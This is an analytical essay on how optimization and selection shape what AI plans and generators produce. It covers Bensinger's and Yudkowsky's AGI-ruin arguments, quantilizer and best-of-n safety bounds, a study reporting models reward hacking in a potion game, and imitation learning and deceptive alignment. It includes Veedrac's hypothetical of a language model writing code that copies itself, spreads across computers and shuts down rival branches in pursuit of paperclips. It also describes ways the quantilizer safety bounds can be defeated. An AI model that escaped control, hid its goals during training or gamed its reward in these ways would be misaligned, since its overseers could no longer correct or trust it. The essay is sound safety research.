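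Charles Ofria wanted to stop his digital organisms from evolving to replicate faster, so he tested each mutant separately and deleted any that replicated faster than its parent. Replication rates eventually rose anyway, because he had used the same inputs in every test and organisms had evolved that stopped replicating when they received those inputs. After he made the test inputs resemble the normal ones, organisms appeared that only sometimes performed the tasks that sped up their replication. One that performed a task half the time had an even chance of passing the test. Ofria finally succeeded by tracking replication in the normal environment and deleting any organism that would have replicated faster than its ancestors.

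Unlike the man in the wheelchair, all these researchers could examine a bad result and run the experiment again. They also had to notice that something was wrong, and Krcah's tipping poles looked like a great success until he watched them move.

The anecdotes cannot show how often fitness functions go wrong, because the organisers asked for surprising stories. They received 90 submissions and published 32. Lehman and colleagues think a mismatch between the intended and actual criterion is probably the most common way digital evolution surprises people, but that judgement is only about surprising results.

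### Scores, means and the three readings

The difference between the score a search reaches and how it gets there matters for all three readings of the claim. The strong reading, that the criterion alone determines the result, is wrong about how the score is reached. Wade's small populations shared a criterion but got smaller in different ways, and Krcah's first score produced both jumpers and towers. The strong reading is more accurate about scores, since the small populations did end up smaller than the controls and the large ones larger, although the plants with shrinking leaves are an exception.

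These experiments do not refute the limit reading, partly because none of them came near the limit. More selection might have favoured whichever kind of beetle population could get smallest, unless several kinds tied. However, the search could not approach the best possible score, a population with no adults, because such a population could not found the next generation.

Failures like the falling towers and empty lists can occur a long way from the limit when the generator rarely produces what the researcher had in mind, so they don't by themselves support the practical reading, on which a search for anything difficult is already close to the limit. They resemble the exploding gas main, but in the worked example of the fire, rescue was 199 times as likely as an explosion before selection, and it took a steep criterion to reverse those odds. Blind variation probably starts with the odds the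 other way round, because far more random arrangements of blocks can topple than can walk. If so, even gentle selection for speed would favour towers.

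## A plan drawn at random from all plans that succeed

Blind variation can favour results that nobody wanted, even under gentle selection, and some writers on AI expect the same of plans. Rob Bensinger makes this case in *The basic reasons I expect AGI ruin* (2023), a Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) article that lists ten reasons he fears artificial general intelligence (AGI) will end in disaster. He defines a plan as a sequence of actions that pushes the world into some hard-to-reach state, and he counts thoughts and written text as actions.

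Bensinger imagines drawing a plan at random, weighted by length, from all the plans that anyone could write in an existing formal language. The only thing known about the plan is that it would achieve some superhuman feat of technology, such as fast whole-brain emulation (running a copy of a human brain on a computer). He thinks pressing a button to carry out the plan would very probably kill everyone.

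A plan that succeeds at something so hard will usually involve gaining enough knowledge and technology to do many other dangerous things. It is also more likely to work if it includes steps to gather resources and remove threats, which writers on AI call *convergent instrumental strategies* because they help with almost any goal. Both kinds of step would endanger people, because their bodies and food supply are resources and because they might build a rival AI. Bensinger allows that some successful plans would be harmless, but he thinks the vast majority would not. He thinks the danger comes from the task itself, whether or not an agent with desires came up with the plan.

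This argument depends on the generator as well as the criterion. Success is pass-or-fail, so selecting for it leaves the successful plans in the proportions they had in the base distribution, which here is the length-weighted draw. The conclusion therefore applies to other generators only if their successful plans resemble those of the random draw. Bensinger argues that they will. He expects current machine learning to produce things more like random plans than like the plans of a civilization of John von Neumanns (an exceptionally gifted mathematician). In a footnote he concedes that neither comparison is a good approximation. He thinks people are optimistic about plans because the plans they know are weak or come from human brains, and that neither will stay true of AI.

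He doesn't think training a system to imitate people would solve the problem, because a system can model humans without being human, just as it can model clouds without being a cloud. He thinks a safe system would need a better generator, one that samples from a much narrower space of plans that are still powerful enough to succeed but far less dangerous.

### Short plans and ruthless plans

Bensinger doesn't specify how length affects a plan's probability. A common convention is to halve the probability for each extra bit. If plan *x* is ℓ(*x*) bits long and succeeds with probability *s*(*x*), then its probability given success is

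$$P(x\mid\text{success})\propto 2^{-\ell(x)}\,s(x)$$

Steps for seizing resources may raise a plan's chance of success from *s* to *s′*, but they also make the plan longer. If they add *m* bits, the longer plan is more probable than the original only when *s′*/*s* is greater than 2<sup>*m*</sup>. Even one extra bit is too many if the original plan already works half the time. If it works once in a million times, the added steps can take up at most 19 bits, or about two characters of ordinary text. A large family of longer additions could together be more probable than the original plan, but the added length still counts heavily against adding ruthless steps to an otherwise decent plan.

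A better argument is that ruthless plans are short. The blogger Raemon gives a version of it in *What's Up With Confusingly Pervasive Goal Directedness?*, which paraphrases a conversation with the researcher John Wentworth. Wentworth imagines a list of all possible plans for curing cancer, ranked by how likely they are to work. He thinks most of the promising ones involve acquiring resources in ways that are bad for people, and *consequentialism*, which here means choosing actions for their expected results. Consequentialism takes far fewer bits to describe than human values do. Under the halving rule, a careless plan would be about 10<sup>30</sup> times as likely as a version that needed 100 extra bits to protect what people care about.

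That enormous ratio depends on a generator that makes a plan less likely with each extra bit needed to describe it. People don't plan that way and, like the rescuers at the burning building, rarely think of options that violate ordinary human values. One commenter on Bensinger's essay also couldn't see why lethal plans would dominate even a simplicity-weighted distribution when the only condition is success.

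Wentworth thinks many people imagine asking an *oracle*, an AI that only answers questions, for 100 plans, finding that about half are reasonable, and rejecting the harmful ones after reading them carefully. Whether this would work depends on the distribution the oracle draws its plans from. Suppose a reader rejects 99.9% of harmful plans and accepts every harmless one. If half the working plans are harmless, only about one accepted plan in 1,000 will be harmful. If one working plan in a million is harmless, the reader will accept about 1,000 harmful plans for each harmless one.

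### The work and the way of doing it

In September 2021, Yudkowsky and Richard Ngo, a more hopeful AI safety researcher, held a long written discussion about how dangerous advanced AI would be. Yudkowsky mentioned an unpublished story from 2002 or 2003 that had inspired the Outcome Pump. In the story, a time traveller's loop has to be consistent, so all its events must lead back to its own beginning. The loop has no mind or desires, but it kills the people who built the time machine, because if they had lived, they would not have let the traveller go back or kept the loop open for so long. Yudkowsky said that this example, together with human intelligence and evolution, finally let him form a general idea of optimization.

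He later asked people to imagine a *paperclip maximizer*, a hypothetical AI whose only goal is to make paperclips, as a malfunctioning time machine whose outputs lead to more paperclips. If certain outputs would kill the programmers and result in more paperclips, that is a fact about the world that any strong enough search could find. He granted that a superintelligence would be weaker than a time machine, since it could not, for example, directly pick the winning ticket in a truly random lottery.

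Ngo asked whether a system could write plans for people to read without being consequentialist. Yudkowsky compared this to asking for "nonwet water", because a useful plan leads to a chosen outcome and so is consequentialist whatever system produces it. Ngo suggested a planner that works only on hypothetical situations. Yudkowsky agreed that the idea made sense and that such a planner might be noticeably less dangerous, but he objected that anyone could give it the real world as its hypothetical situation. Ngo also suggested limiting the output to a short, high-level plan. Yudkowsky replied that he could easily write a safe program that prints an instruction telling Ngo to save the world, but that the danger comes with the work of finding a plan that people couldn't have found themselves.

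Ngo agreed that for extremely advanced systems the task matters more than the method. But he asked whether developers could get a system only somewhat beyond human ability to spend 99% of its time on the problem and 1% on manipulating the people who would carry out the plan. Yudkowsky answered that a system designing nanotechnology would be lethal if it spent 1% of its time thinking about how to kill its operators. This is a good reply if the system can work out how to kill them in that time and include the result in every plan. A system that makes one harmful plan in a hundred is a different case, because the other 99 are safe to carry out.

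Two months later, Rohin Shah and Yudkowsky discussed the same debate. Shah had summarised it for his *Alignment Newsletter*, including the suggestion that narrow AI systems might safely help with alignment research, the study of how to make AI do what people intend. Yudkowsky called this implausible. He said such systems would be dangerous "in virtue of the lethally powerful work they are doing", however they did it. He also saw no significant improvement in having people carry out the plans, since plans too weak to do much harm would also be too weak to save the world.

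Yudkowsky's forecast also depends on which AI systems training is likely to produce. He told Ngo that someone could in principle build an AI that drives red cars but not blue ones, but that the first AI training found that could drive red cars would probably drive blue ones too. Likewise, he expected training to find general planners before it found systems that could design nanotechnology without understanding people. He thought a shallow system might prove a theorem slightly beyond human reach by memorising patterns and searching deeply, without becoming dangerous. He listed a shallow system that could design nanotechnology among the more plausible miracles. These claims about training could be wrong even if most successful plans are lethal.

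Shah agreed that consequentialist reasoning was dangerous and that powerful plans required it, but he was more optimistic. A written plan can cause extinction only if the people carrying it out fail to notice where it leads, so keeping them involved raises the level of intelligence at which disaster becomes possible. He thought AI might be able to do something decisive before reaching that level. He also expected AI heuristics to gradually become less shallow, while he took Yudkowsky to expect a sharper change.

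### Chess, poetry and cancer

Commenting on Raemon's post, Ngo replaced "cure cancer" with other tasks, including beating a grandmaster at chess, writing a poem as good as Shakespeare's, solving the Riemann hypothesis, founding a billion-dollar company and taking over the galaxy. The argument has the same structure each time, yet it clearly fails for chess. Ngo was willing to concede that it works for taking over the galaxy, but he asked what makes curing cancer one of the dangerous tasks.

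Some commenters answered that tasks are more dangerous when they are harder and more entangled with the real world. Others doubted that even chess was safe. One imagined an oracle that advises the player to ask the grandmaster about his trip to Madrid. The grandmaster takes this as a hint that the player knows about an affair, and loses on purpose. Ngo replied that a highly intelligent agent would probably misbehave on almost any task, but that this gives little information about the *first* AI able to do a particular task, which might be much less agentic.

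Chess programs are safe partly because their programmers restrict them to legal moves. Blackmail isn't among those moves, so no amount of selection can make such a program blackmail anyone. It is harder to write a list of permitted moves for curing cancer, although some scientific problems allow one. In his discussion with Ngo, Yudkowsky treated AlphaFold 2, which predicts the shapes of proteins, as safe. He said a successor could perhaps design nanofactories just as safely if that were the same kind of problem, but he didn't believe it was.

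### A language model asked for paperclips

*Optimality is the tiger, and agents are its teeth*, by Veedrac, applies the argument to a language model. Veedrac's model has better intuition than any human, but it has no memory, no wants and no more than about ten seconds of coherent human-equivalent thought at a time. A user asks for the best way to get lots of paperclips by tomorrow, and the model recommends buying them online. When the user asks for a better way, the model responds with a short program that would prompt the model for a list of ideas, prompt it again for code to carry out each idea, and run all the code.

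The user reads the program and doesn't run it. Veedrac then describes what might have happened if the user had run it. The program might have crashed or placed many orders for paperclips. Or one call to the model might have returned code to improve the poor coordination between calls by telling later ones how much time was left. That code would have had to recreate the program that called it, and the new version could have improved itself further. The programs would have spread across the local computers. One branch would have started storing its results in a database, become better coordinated than the others and shut them down. The model would have been no smarter, but it would have become part of a powerful search for paperclips.

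Veedrac gives no probabilities for these steps. Many branches run at the same time and only one has to survive, so the search can succeed even if some steps are unlikely. But it still relies heavily on the generator. The model's first answer was the ordinary human one, and it produced the program only when the user asked for something better. The model must also write code good enough to keep working through many rounds of changes. In a comment on *Optimality is the tiger, and agents are its teeth*, a critic complains that Veedrac started from an intuition and presented elaborate explanations of it as an argument. The critic also thinks agency and optimization power are clearly related.

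In another variation, the user forbids the model to run anything and asks only for advice about a paperclip factory. The model helps him invent self-replicating nanotechnology, which works as intended and stays under his control. But a short string of bits sent to the machine could now kill everyone. This resembles Bensinger's point that success at a very hard task tends to produce dangerous abilities. The danger would remain even if the model had humanlike ideas, because people also invent things that others can misuse.

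### Pope's objection

Quintin Pope, a machine learning researcher, replied to an early draft of Bensinger's argument on Twitter. He thought Bensinger had assumed a very pessimistic base distribution over plans and had done little to defend it. Training does not pick at random from all the neural networks that fit the data. Evolution, which shaped human brains, is also a search process, yet Bensinger himself says human plans don't look like random ones. Pope took this as evidence against expecting other searches to produce random-looking plans. He also thought that brains and language models work on similar principles and get most of their ability from learning to predict.

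Some readers answered that training does sample at random, but with a bias towards certain networks, such as simple ones. Pope replied that any process can be described that way, including human learning. He said that to reach a conclusion about doom, Bensinger would have to specify which distribution he means and how it differs from the one that produces human plans. Pope is right, because the selection formula works for any base distribution, and so we can't tell whether a plan is dangerous just from calling it random.

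A commenter called dxu asked why it wasn't enough that the distributions differ, since an arbitrary set of biases unlike our own would be unlikely to sample the same kinds of plans. Pope didn't think this followed. He argued that people's biases differ too, and that even split-brain patients, whose brain halves have lost their main connection, don't have wholly alien values. He added that training on human data seems to give networks somewhat humanlike biases. Another commenter agreed with dxu and expected a network to differ from a person much more than any two people differ from each other. This commenter called the human data a "ray of hope" but put the burden of proof on anyone who expects things to turn out fine.

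The burden of proof matters when deciding whether to build a dangerous machine, but it is not evidence of how often the machine's plans would be harmful. Pope himself thought the evidence on whether brains and networks develop similar biases was mixed but slightly or moderately favored similarity, and that the implications for alignment were unclear.

Another participant went further than Pope and called language models distillations of human thought that are not alien at all, but did not claim that this resemblance makes them safe, since people often harm one another. Someone replied that similar data and a similar training objective don't guarantee similar thinking. An ideal predictor with unlimited computing power could learn from the same data and reason nothing like a person, so researchers would have to look inside a model and compare its concepts with ours to find out whether it thinks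 like us.

### The harmful share of successes

Whether a difference between two generators matters depends on how many of their successes are harmful. The probability of harm given success is

$$P(\text{harm}\mid\text{success})=\frac{P(\text{harm and success})}{P(\text{success})}$$

Suppose that two generators attempt the same task under the same criterion and are equally likely to succeed:

| | Generator A | Generator B |
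|---|---|---|
| Any success | 1 in 1 billion | 1 in 1 billion |
| Harmful success | 1 in 10 billion | 1 in 1 trillion |
| Harmful share of successes | 10% | 0.1% |

Filtering for success shifts the distribution by 20.7 nats in both cases, but a success from A is 100 times as likely to be harmful as one from the other generator. A task's difficulty therefore doesn't determine how dangerous its solutions will be. Bensinger's conclusion requires nearly all of a generator's successes to be harmful, which could be true of some generator but isn't true of either of these.

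By the same numbers, reading a generator's ordinary output is a poor way to judge it. In a million drafts, A has about one chance in 10,000 of producing a harmful success, and B has one in a million. A researcher who read all those drafts would probably see no successes of any kind, and so could not tell the two generators apart. The drafts might all seem humanlike even if a generator's rare successes would not.

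Harder tasks make both kinds of success rarer, but not necessarily at the same rate. Suppose a generator proposes *r* considerate plans for every ruthless one, and the task has *n* stages. At each stage, a ruthless plan is *c* times as likely to get through as a considerate one. Among the plans that succeed, the odds of ruthless to considerate are then

$$\frac{c^n}{r}$$

With *r* = 1,000 and *c* = 2, ruthless plans become the majority of the successes at the tenth stage. A far more humanlike generator, with *r* = 1,000,000, delays this only to the twentieth stage. But if *c* is less than 1, the ruthless share of the successes shrinks as the task gets harder.

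Bensinger's argument for convergent strategies amounts to a claim that *c* is greater than 1 for superhuman feats. This is plausible for a plan that nobody could stop, but less so for one that needs other people's laboratories, money and trust, because those people may help a considerate plan and obstruct a ruthless one.

### Which plans get generated

No computer could carry out Bensinger's random draw, because almost all possible plans would be useless. In a separate discussion of whether AI systems will contain a general search process, one commenter pointed out that a model with 10<sup>15</sup> computing operations to spend can't compare 10<sup>100</sup> plans. It might compare ten or a million, but the result would depend mostly on which plans it had generated. If one in a billion generated plans succeeds, a million plans have only a 0.1% chance of including a success. A system that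 regularly solves such a task must have a much better way of generating plans, and its successful plans may be nothing like those drawn at random.

Wentworth replied that search need not mean guessing and checking. The route-finding method A\* uses an estimate of the remaining distance to decide which path to explore next. In a maze, a program can use the straight-line distance, ignoring walls, as this estimate for any destination. Wentworth expected AI systems to learn many shortcuts that depend on the environment but not on the goal, and he suggested that convergent subgoals might be among them. If so, a system that learns to generate good plans for many goals may also learn to propose gathering resources, even though it never draws plans at random.

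The other commenter expected the best shortcuts to be more specialised. An A\* search built for a single goal would do better with shortcuts designed for that goal, and AI systems would probably stay closely tuned to the domains they trained in. On that view, training on one kind of work could produce a generator that is very good at that work and seldom proposes seizing resources.

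## Five drafts from a language model, or the best of all possible texts

Pretraining on human writing produces a generator that is very good at writing more of it. Suppose someone wants a 600-token essay in praise of a company. She could have GPT-3, an early language model, write five essays and use a sentiment classifier (a program that scores how positive a text is) to pick the most positive. Or she could search every possible 600-token text for the one with the highest score, with a bonus for texts to which GPT-3 assigns a high probability.

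The example comes from an online debate about how an AI should choose plans. The participant who proposed it expected the five drafts to yield a reasonable essay most of the time, and the full search to yield "good good good good" for 600 tokens. It was a thought experiment, and nobody in the debate reported running it.

The debate was about AI designs in which one part proposes plans and another grades them. Critics argued that a part built only to raise the grade will look for plans that fool the grader. Others replied that people choose plans by grading them too. One participant answered that the brain seems to start from plausible plans and nudge them towards ones that would work. He thought that without the sense of what is plausible, the best-graded plan would be nonsense. In his view, sampling from a conditioned model and maximizing a score are different operations, which require different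 code and give different results.

### The most probable text is not a typical one

A bonus for probability doesn't rule out gibberish, because the most probable outcome can be very unlike a typical one. If a coin lands heads 60% of the time, the most likely sequence of 100 flips is all heads, although it happens only about once in 10<sup>22</sup> tries. Any particular sequence with about 60 heads is less likely, but there are vastly more of them.

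Essays work the same way. Suppose that each token in an ordinary essay has, on average, a one-in-ten chance given the text before it. Any particular essay of 600 tokens then has a probability of 10<sup>−600</sup>, and there are about 10<sup>600</sup> such essays. Suppose also that the first ten repetitions of "good" have a one-in-a-hundred chance each, and that each later repetition has a 95% chance because the pattern is established. A string of 600 repetitions then has a probability of about 7 × 10<sup>−34</sup>. That is far too small for anyone to see it in five drafts, but it is about 7 × 10<sup>566</sup> times the probability of any particular ordinary essay. A search over single texts would therefore give the repetition a far larger bonus than any real essay.

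The participant suspected this would be true even of a perfect model of human language, if the texts were long enough. He also thought a real model's probabilities would be less reliable for strange texts, which would give a full search more errors to exploit.

### Conditioning as maximizing with a penalty

Another participant replied that sampling from a conditioned model *is* a kind of maximizing, with a cost for departing from the model. Let *M* be the model's distribution over texts and *u*(*x*) the score of text *x*. Instead of choosing a text, choose a whole distribution Π so as to maximize the expected score minus a penalty:

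$$J(\Pi)=\sum_x \Pi(x)\,u(x)-\beta\,D_{\text{KL}}(\Pi\,\|\,M)$$

The number β is the price of each nat of distance from *M*. (The participant set it to 1.) To find the best Π, consider the distribution

$$\Pi^*(x)=\frac{M(x)\,e^{u(x)/\beta}}{Z},\qquad Z=\sum_x M(x)\,e^{u(x)/\beta}$$

Taking logarithms and rearranging gives *u*(*x*) = β ln(Π\*(*x*)/*M*(*x*)) + β ln *Z*. When this replaces *u*(*x*) in the first equation, the terms in *M* cancel, which leaves

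$$J(\Pi)=\beta\ln Z-\beta\,D_{\text{KL}}(\Pi\,\|\,\Pi^*)$$

The first term doesn't depend on Π. The KL divergence in the second is never negative and is zero only when Π equals Π\*, so Π\* is the unique best choice. Korbak and colleagues gave this result for reinforcement learning with a KL penalty.

Ordinary conditioning is a limiting case. If texts that pass some test score 0 and texts that fail score −*c*, each failing text's weight relative to the passing texts is multiplied by e<sup>−*c*/β</sup>. As *c* grows, this factor goes to zero, leaving *M* restricted to the texts that pass.

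After some discussion, the participant who had proposed the distinction accepted this in substance but denied that it established what he doubted. It shows that conditioning solves a maximization problem over *distributions*. It does not show that a text sampled from the conditioned model solves any maximization problem over *texts*. Another way of writing the same objective makes the difference visible:

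$$J(\Pi)=\sum_x \Pi(x)\,\big[u(x)+\beta\ln M(x)\big]+\beta\,H(\Pi)$$

Here *H*(Π) is the *entropy* of Π, −ΣΠ(*x*) ln Π(*x*), which measures how widely Π spreads its probability. A search for one text can only compare distributions that put all their probability on a single text, and those have zero entropy. The search therefore maximizes only the part in square brackets, the score plus a bonus for probability, with no reward for spreading probability across texts.

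With the numbers from the essay example and β = 1, the probability term is −1,382 for an ordinary essay and −76 for the repetition. A search for the single best text therefore picks the repetition unless the classifier scores the essay at least 1,305 points higher. But a distribution spread evenly over all 10<sup>600</sup> ordinary essays has an entropy of 1,382 nats, which cancels its penalty. The repetition would then have to score 76 points higher than the essays to become as likely as all of them together, which is impossible if the classifier's scores run from 0 to 1.

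If ordinary essays score 0.9 and the repetition scores 1, the repetition can still overtake them, but only once β falls below about 0.0013, and unusually gushing essays might overtake both before then. As β approaches zero, both operations return only top-scoring texts, so they agree in the limit despite differing greatly under moderate selection.

The participants also disagreed about the region near that limit. Conditioning a model on an extremely improbable event may produce nonsense because of the *optimizer's curse*, the tendency for the option with the highest estimated value among many to be overestimated. The participant who had defended the equivalence agreed that this could happen, but thought a more capable AI might instead find improbable texts with large and reliable effects on the world. The algebra can't settle this, because the answer depends on which improbable texts score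 well and whether their scores are accurate.

### Quantilizers and the factor bound

One response to this uncertainty is to limit how far selection can go. In 2015 Jessica Taylor, a research fellow at MIRI, proposed a design called a *quantilizer*. MIRI's *New paper* (2015) explains that a quantilizer ranks the actions in some base distribution by expected score and picks one at random from the top few per cent. The base distribution might weight each action by how likely a person is to take it. If people would hardly ever reduce cancer deaths by spreading some other fatal disease, a quantilizer will rarely do so either, even if a badly written score favours it.

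Let *p* be the base distribution, *q* the fraction kept and *T* the set of actions in the top fraction. The quantilizer takes each action in *T* with probability *p*(*x*)/*q* and never takes any other. (If tied actions straddle the boundary, it counts only part of their probability.) Let *B* be any set of bad actions. Then

$$P_q(B)=\sum_{x\in B\cap T}\frac{p(x)}{q}\;\le\;\frac{1}{q}\sum_{x\in B}p(x)=\frac{p(B)}{q}$$

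So a quantilizer, like a pass-or-fail filter on the Outcome Pump, can multiply the probability of any bad event by at most 1/*q*. The proof assumes nothing about the score, so the bound holds even if someone designed the score to favour disasters. The same reasoning applies to average harm. Picking from the top 10% causes at most 10 times as much harm on average as acting from the base distribution, and picking from the top 1% causes at most 100 times as much.

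No method that never multiplies an action's probability by more than 1/*q* can get a higher expected score than a quantilizer. The best such a method can do is give the highest-scoring action as much probability as the limit allows, then the next highest, and so on until the probabilities add up to one, which is what a quantilizer does.

A similar bound applies to *best-of-n*, the method that draws *n* drafts and keeps the one with the highest score. A bad draft can be selected only if it is among the *n*, so the chance of selecting one is at most *n* times the chance that a single draft is bad. Suppose a model writes something disastrous once in a billion drafts, and a scorer selects one of 1,000. Even if the scorer always gives disastrous drafts the highest scores, the chance of selecting one is at most one in a million. In the essay example, drawing five drafts raises the chance of "good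 good good good" from about 7 × 10<sup>−34</sup> to at most 4 × 10<sup>−33</sup>.

A limit on KL divergence alone gives much weaker protection, because KL divergence is an average and can stay small while a rare event becomes far more likely. Raising a one-in-a-billion event to one in a hundred, and leaving everything else in proportion, makes the event ten million times as likely but moves the distribution only 0.15 nats from its base. A quantilizer that keeps the top thousandth is 6.9 nats from the base, yet it can raise that event only to one in a million. The penalized optimum is safer than a KL limit alone if the scores have a limited range. With scores from 0 to 1, it can multiply any text's probability by at most e<sup>1/β</sup>, which is about 22,000 when β is 0.1, but there is no such maximum when scores have no upper limit.

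Adding a bonus for probable actions doesn't help an agent that still picks the single best action. According to *when to use quantilization*, which restates Taylor's results, such an agent tends to settle on one fixed action, and the hidden loss from that action could be any size. The agent is doing the same kind of search as one for the best of all possible texts, but over actions instead of essays.

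### Hard tasks and unsafe bases

The bound is useful only if success is much more common than disaster in the base distribution. The table assumes that disaster has a base rate of one in a billion and that the scorer always ranks a disastrous draft above the others. It compares an easier task, where one draft in 1,000 succeeds, with a harder one, where one in a trillion does.

| Drafts | Highest chance of disaster | Chance that some draft succeeds: easier task | Chance that some draft succeeds: harder task |
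|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 in 1 billion | 0.1% | 1 in 1 trillion |
| 1,000 | 1 in 1 million | 63% | 1 in 1 billion |
| 1 million | 0.1% | nearly 100% | 1 in 1 million |
| 1 billion | 63% | nearly 100% | 0.1% |
| 1 trillion | nearly 100% | nearly 100% | 63% |

For the easier task, a few thousand drafts are enough, and the bound remains reassuring. For the harder task, any search large enough to be likely to succeed is also large enough to make the bound useless. Disaster doesn't necessarily follow, because a real scorer may not favour it, but safety would then depend on the scorer. On the practical reading, all very hard tasks are like the harder one.

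The base distribution must also be safe. *explained simply quantilizers* suggests approximating a quantilizer by sampling from a language model before any reinforcement learning, provided one trusts the model to predict the safe distribution correctly. A model trained on villains' speeches as well as recipes doesn't automatically meet that condition. A prompt that makes harmful text a thousand times as common uses up the margin that the bound allowed in the earlier example.

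One critic of quantilizers pointed out that when the base distribution favours short plans, a quantilizer can choose the same plan as a maximizer. Under the halving rule in Bensinger's argument, a 20-bit plan has a probability of about one in a million. If that plan scores highest, a quantilizer that keeps only the top millionth will always choose it, as would a maximizer limited to 20-bit plans. Another commenter compared a robot that picks from the best quarter of human actions to a human imitator working with a superintelligence that can send it only two bits. Those two bits select among things people already do, but if the base were short programs instead of human actions, a few more bits might specify something no person would do.

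Repeated selection also weakens the guarantee. A quantilizer that keeps the top eighth of actions can multiply the risk by 8, but if it chooses separately in two games, some pairs of actions can become 64 times as likely. If a system picks the better of two candidates for each token of a 600-token essay, instead of comparing finished essays, the factor can reach 2<sup>600</sup>, or about 10<sup>180</sup>, which would give no protection against text like "good good good good".

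In a more elaborate example, an AI buys or sells one share every minute. Another computer records each trade as a 0 or a 1 and, after a million trades, runs the record as a program. Each trade is ordinary, but the sequence could encode a dangerous AI. The person who devised this example offered it as proof that limiting each choice doesn't limit the danger of all the choices combined, but thought that independent choices would usually be harmless.

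Finally, the guarantee limits only losses, and ordinary actions may also have hidden benefits. Suppose half the things people do indirectly cause a loss of 1,000, and the other half cause an equal gain, so the average effect is zero. If the score favours the harmful half, a quantilizer that keeps the top half will lose 1,000 every time. The bound still holds, because the average loss, leaving out gains, has only doubled, but there are no longer any gains to offset it. *When to use quantilization* concludes that if hidden harms and benefits can both be unlimited, only exact imitation of the base distribution keeps a guarantee. Quantilizing works best when actions can be much worse than they look but not much better.

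In one example from a discussion of the same work, schools choose teachers at random from those whose pupils score above some threshold. This works if only a limited number of teachers inflate their pupils' scores by teaching to the test. If teachers hear about the threshold and all start teaching to the test, the base distribution changes, and a bound calculated from the old distribution no longer applies.

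### Do language models choose as people do?

Everyone in the essay example assumed that a language model's drafts would be fairly normal. That is plausible for an essay, because the model has many human examples to follow. It is less obvious that a model would choose the same goals as a person, which matters when the model decides what to try next.

*Language Model Goal Selection Differs from Humans' in a Self-Directed Learning Task* (Molinaro, August and colleagues, 2026) compares five models with 175 people who had played a computer game about alchemy. The game has six potions, and brewing one requires the right ingredients in the right order. Some potions need two ingredients and others four, and some recipes help with others. On each turn, the player chooses a potion, tries a recipe and learns whether it worked. After a practice stage, the player has 144 turns to try whichever potions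 they like, followed by a surprise test on all six. People received no extra pay for learning recipes, so any exploring they did was largely for its own sake.

The researchers turned the game into text and ran each model 50 times. They measured the variety of each player's choices by their entropy, which is zero if the player always picks the same potion and 1.79 if all six get equal shares. The averages were:

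| | Variety of goals | Same goal as last turn | Correct recipes in free play | Correct recipes in the test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 1.67 | 54% | 40% | 64% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 1.51 | 53% | 70% | 99% |
| GPT-5 | 0.12 | 93% | 87% | 22% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.12 | 93% | 7% | 16% |
| Qwen3 32B | 0.20 | 94% | 68% | 19% |
| Centaur | 1.41 | 35% | 26% | 17% |

People spread their choices almost evenly, learned the recipes gradually and then often rehearsed them in turn. GPT-5 typically found one recipe, usually an easy one, and brewed that potion for the rest of the game. In free play it succeeded more often than people did, but it did much worse on the later test. Molinaro and colleagues call this *reward hacking*, meaning that the model exploited a known way of getting positive feedback, although nothing in the game encouraged it to.

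Gemini 2.5 Pro came closest to the human pattern, but its choices were less varied than people's. It also learned nearly every recipe in almost every run, whereas people's results differed widely. Centaur, a model trained on psychology experiments to imitate human behaviour, repeated goals less than people did and remembered little. To check whether a model might resemble some unusual person, the researchers measured how far each run was from the most similar human player. All five models were significantly farther from their nearest person than people were from theirs.

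Asking the models to reason step by step made little difference overall. It raised Gemini's variety to 1.70, slightly above the human average, but GPT-5's fell to 0.04. Telling GPT-5 to act as a student in the original experiment left its variety at 0.08. The same general differences appeared when acrobatic moves or made-up words replaced the potions, although Claude got many more recipes right in the acrobatic version.

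This is good evidence that fluent, humanlike prose doesn't guarantee humanlike choices. It is weaker evidence about the base distributions that a quantilizer would use. The models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic had all been trained further after pretraining, which may have narrowed their choices. GPT-5 also ran with minimal reasoning effort in the main experiment, and newer models might behave differently, although the conclusions held when GPT-5.4 played the original on-screen game. Also, no choice of potion can hurt anyone, whereas the factor bound depends on harmful proposals being rare. A model that brews the same potion 130 times in a row may meet that condition better than a person would. The drawback of its narrowness is mostly that the search would cover few distinct ideas, even with a thousand drafts.

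### Imitation without selection

Cohen and Hutter argue in *Imitation Learning is Probably Existentially Safe* that a system that imitated people well would be very unlikely to cause human extinction. No person has ever gained total control over humanity, and very few would accept extinction if they had, so a system that took control and then let everyone die would be a terrible imitation of a human being. Training a system to be indistinguishable from people therefore makes it safer, and anyone who expects the opposite has to explain how such strong training could fail so badly.

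David Krueger had suggested that a learner might pursue X by seizing every available resource, because "achieve X as well as possible" is often a simpler rule than "achieve X as a person would". Cohen and Hutter reply that nobody in the training data behaves like that, so a rule that predicts such behaviour fits the data badly, however simple it is. Even an author who agonizes for hours over a sentence is easy to distinguish from someone who takes over the world to make sure the sentence is good.

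Yudkowsky has argued that a system able to simulate a person reasoning about means and ends must contain the ability to reason that way. Cohen and Hutter accept this, but point out that a planning routine needs a goal, a list of possible actions and a model of their effects. If the system uses the routine to predict what an office worker will do, the output is just a prediction, and nothing in the system carries out the plan. They make a similar point about Gwern Branwen's story in which a model comes to predict its own actions as those of a fictional AI that conquers the world. An imitator would continue the story as a human novelist would, and novelists don't know how to conquer the world.

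The most disputed case is *deceptive alignment*, in which a network contains an agent with its own goals that imitates people during training only to avoid being changed. Cohen and Hutter think such an agent would have no reason to believe in a world that lasts beyond its own brief computation. They also argue that its only useful act during training would be to approve the output of whichever part does the imitating. Training should gradually remove the agent, since a constant "yes" would work equally well. They admit that the argument is not conclusive and partly depends on how the network is built.

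Their case is persuasive for a system that imitates well and does nothing else. Current products don't qualify because their training went beyond imitation, and in the potion game they were easy to tell from people. But even an excellent imitator's usual output may not show what a search built around it would return. Training to predict human text heavily penalizes a model for giving too little probability to what people wrote, but hardly penalizes it for giving a little probability to what nobody would write. If a model assigns a millionth of its probability to inhuman texts and is otherwise perfect, its average loss rises by only about a millionth of a nat per text. No practical comparison with human writing would reveal the difference.

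Used alone, that model produces an inhuman text once in a million drafts. If a scorer happens to rate such texts highest, choosing the top-scoring draft from a million will return one 63% of the time. Selection could also make the rarest human ideas appear more often. If one person in 100 million would propose some atrocious plan, choosing the top-scoring proposal from 1,000 perfectly imitated people could produce it as often as once in 100,000 searches.

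Selection also weakens the premise that the output resembles a person's. No one writes a million essays and publishes the best, so the winner may be easy to tell from human work even if every draft came from a flawless imitator. Cohen and Hutter limit their reassurance to imitators, which they contrast with reinforcement learners and long-term planners that are "trained to be as competent as possible, not as human-like as possible". Keeping the best of five imitated drafts is still very close to imitation, because it can make any outcome at most five times as likely. With a million drafts, the mistakes an imitator makes one time in a million matter as much as its ordinary behaviour.

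## Best-of-n sampling against a flawed scorer
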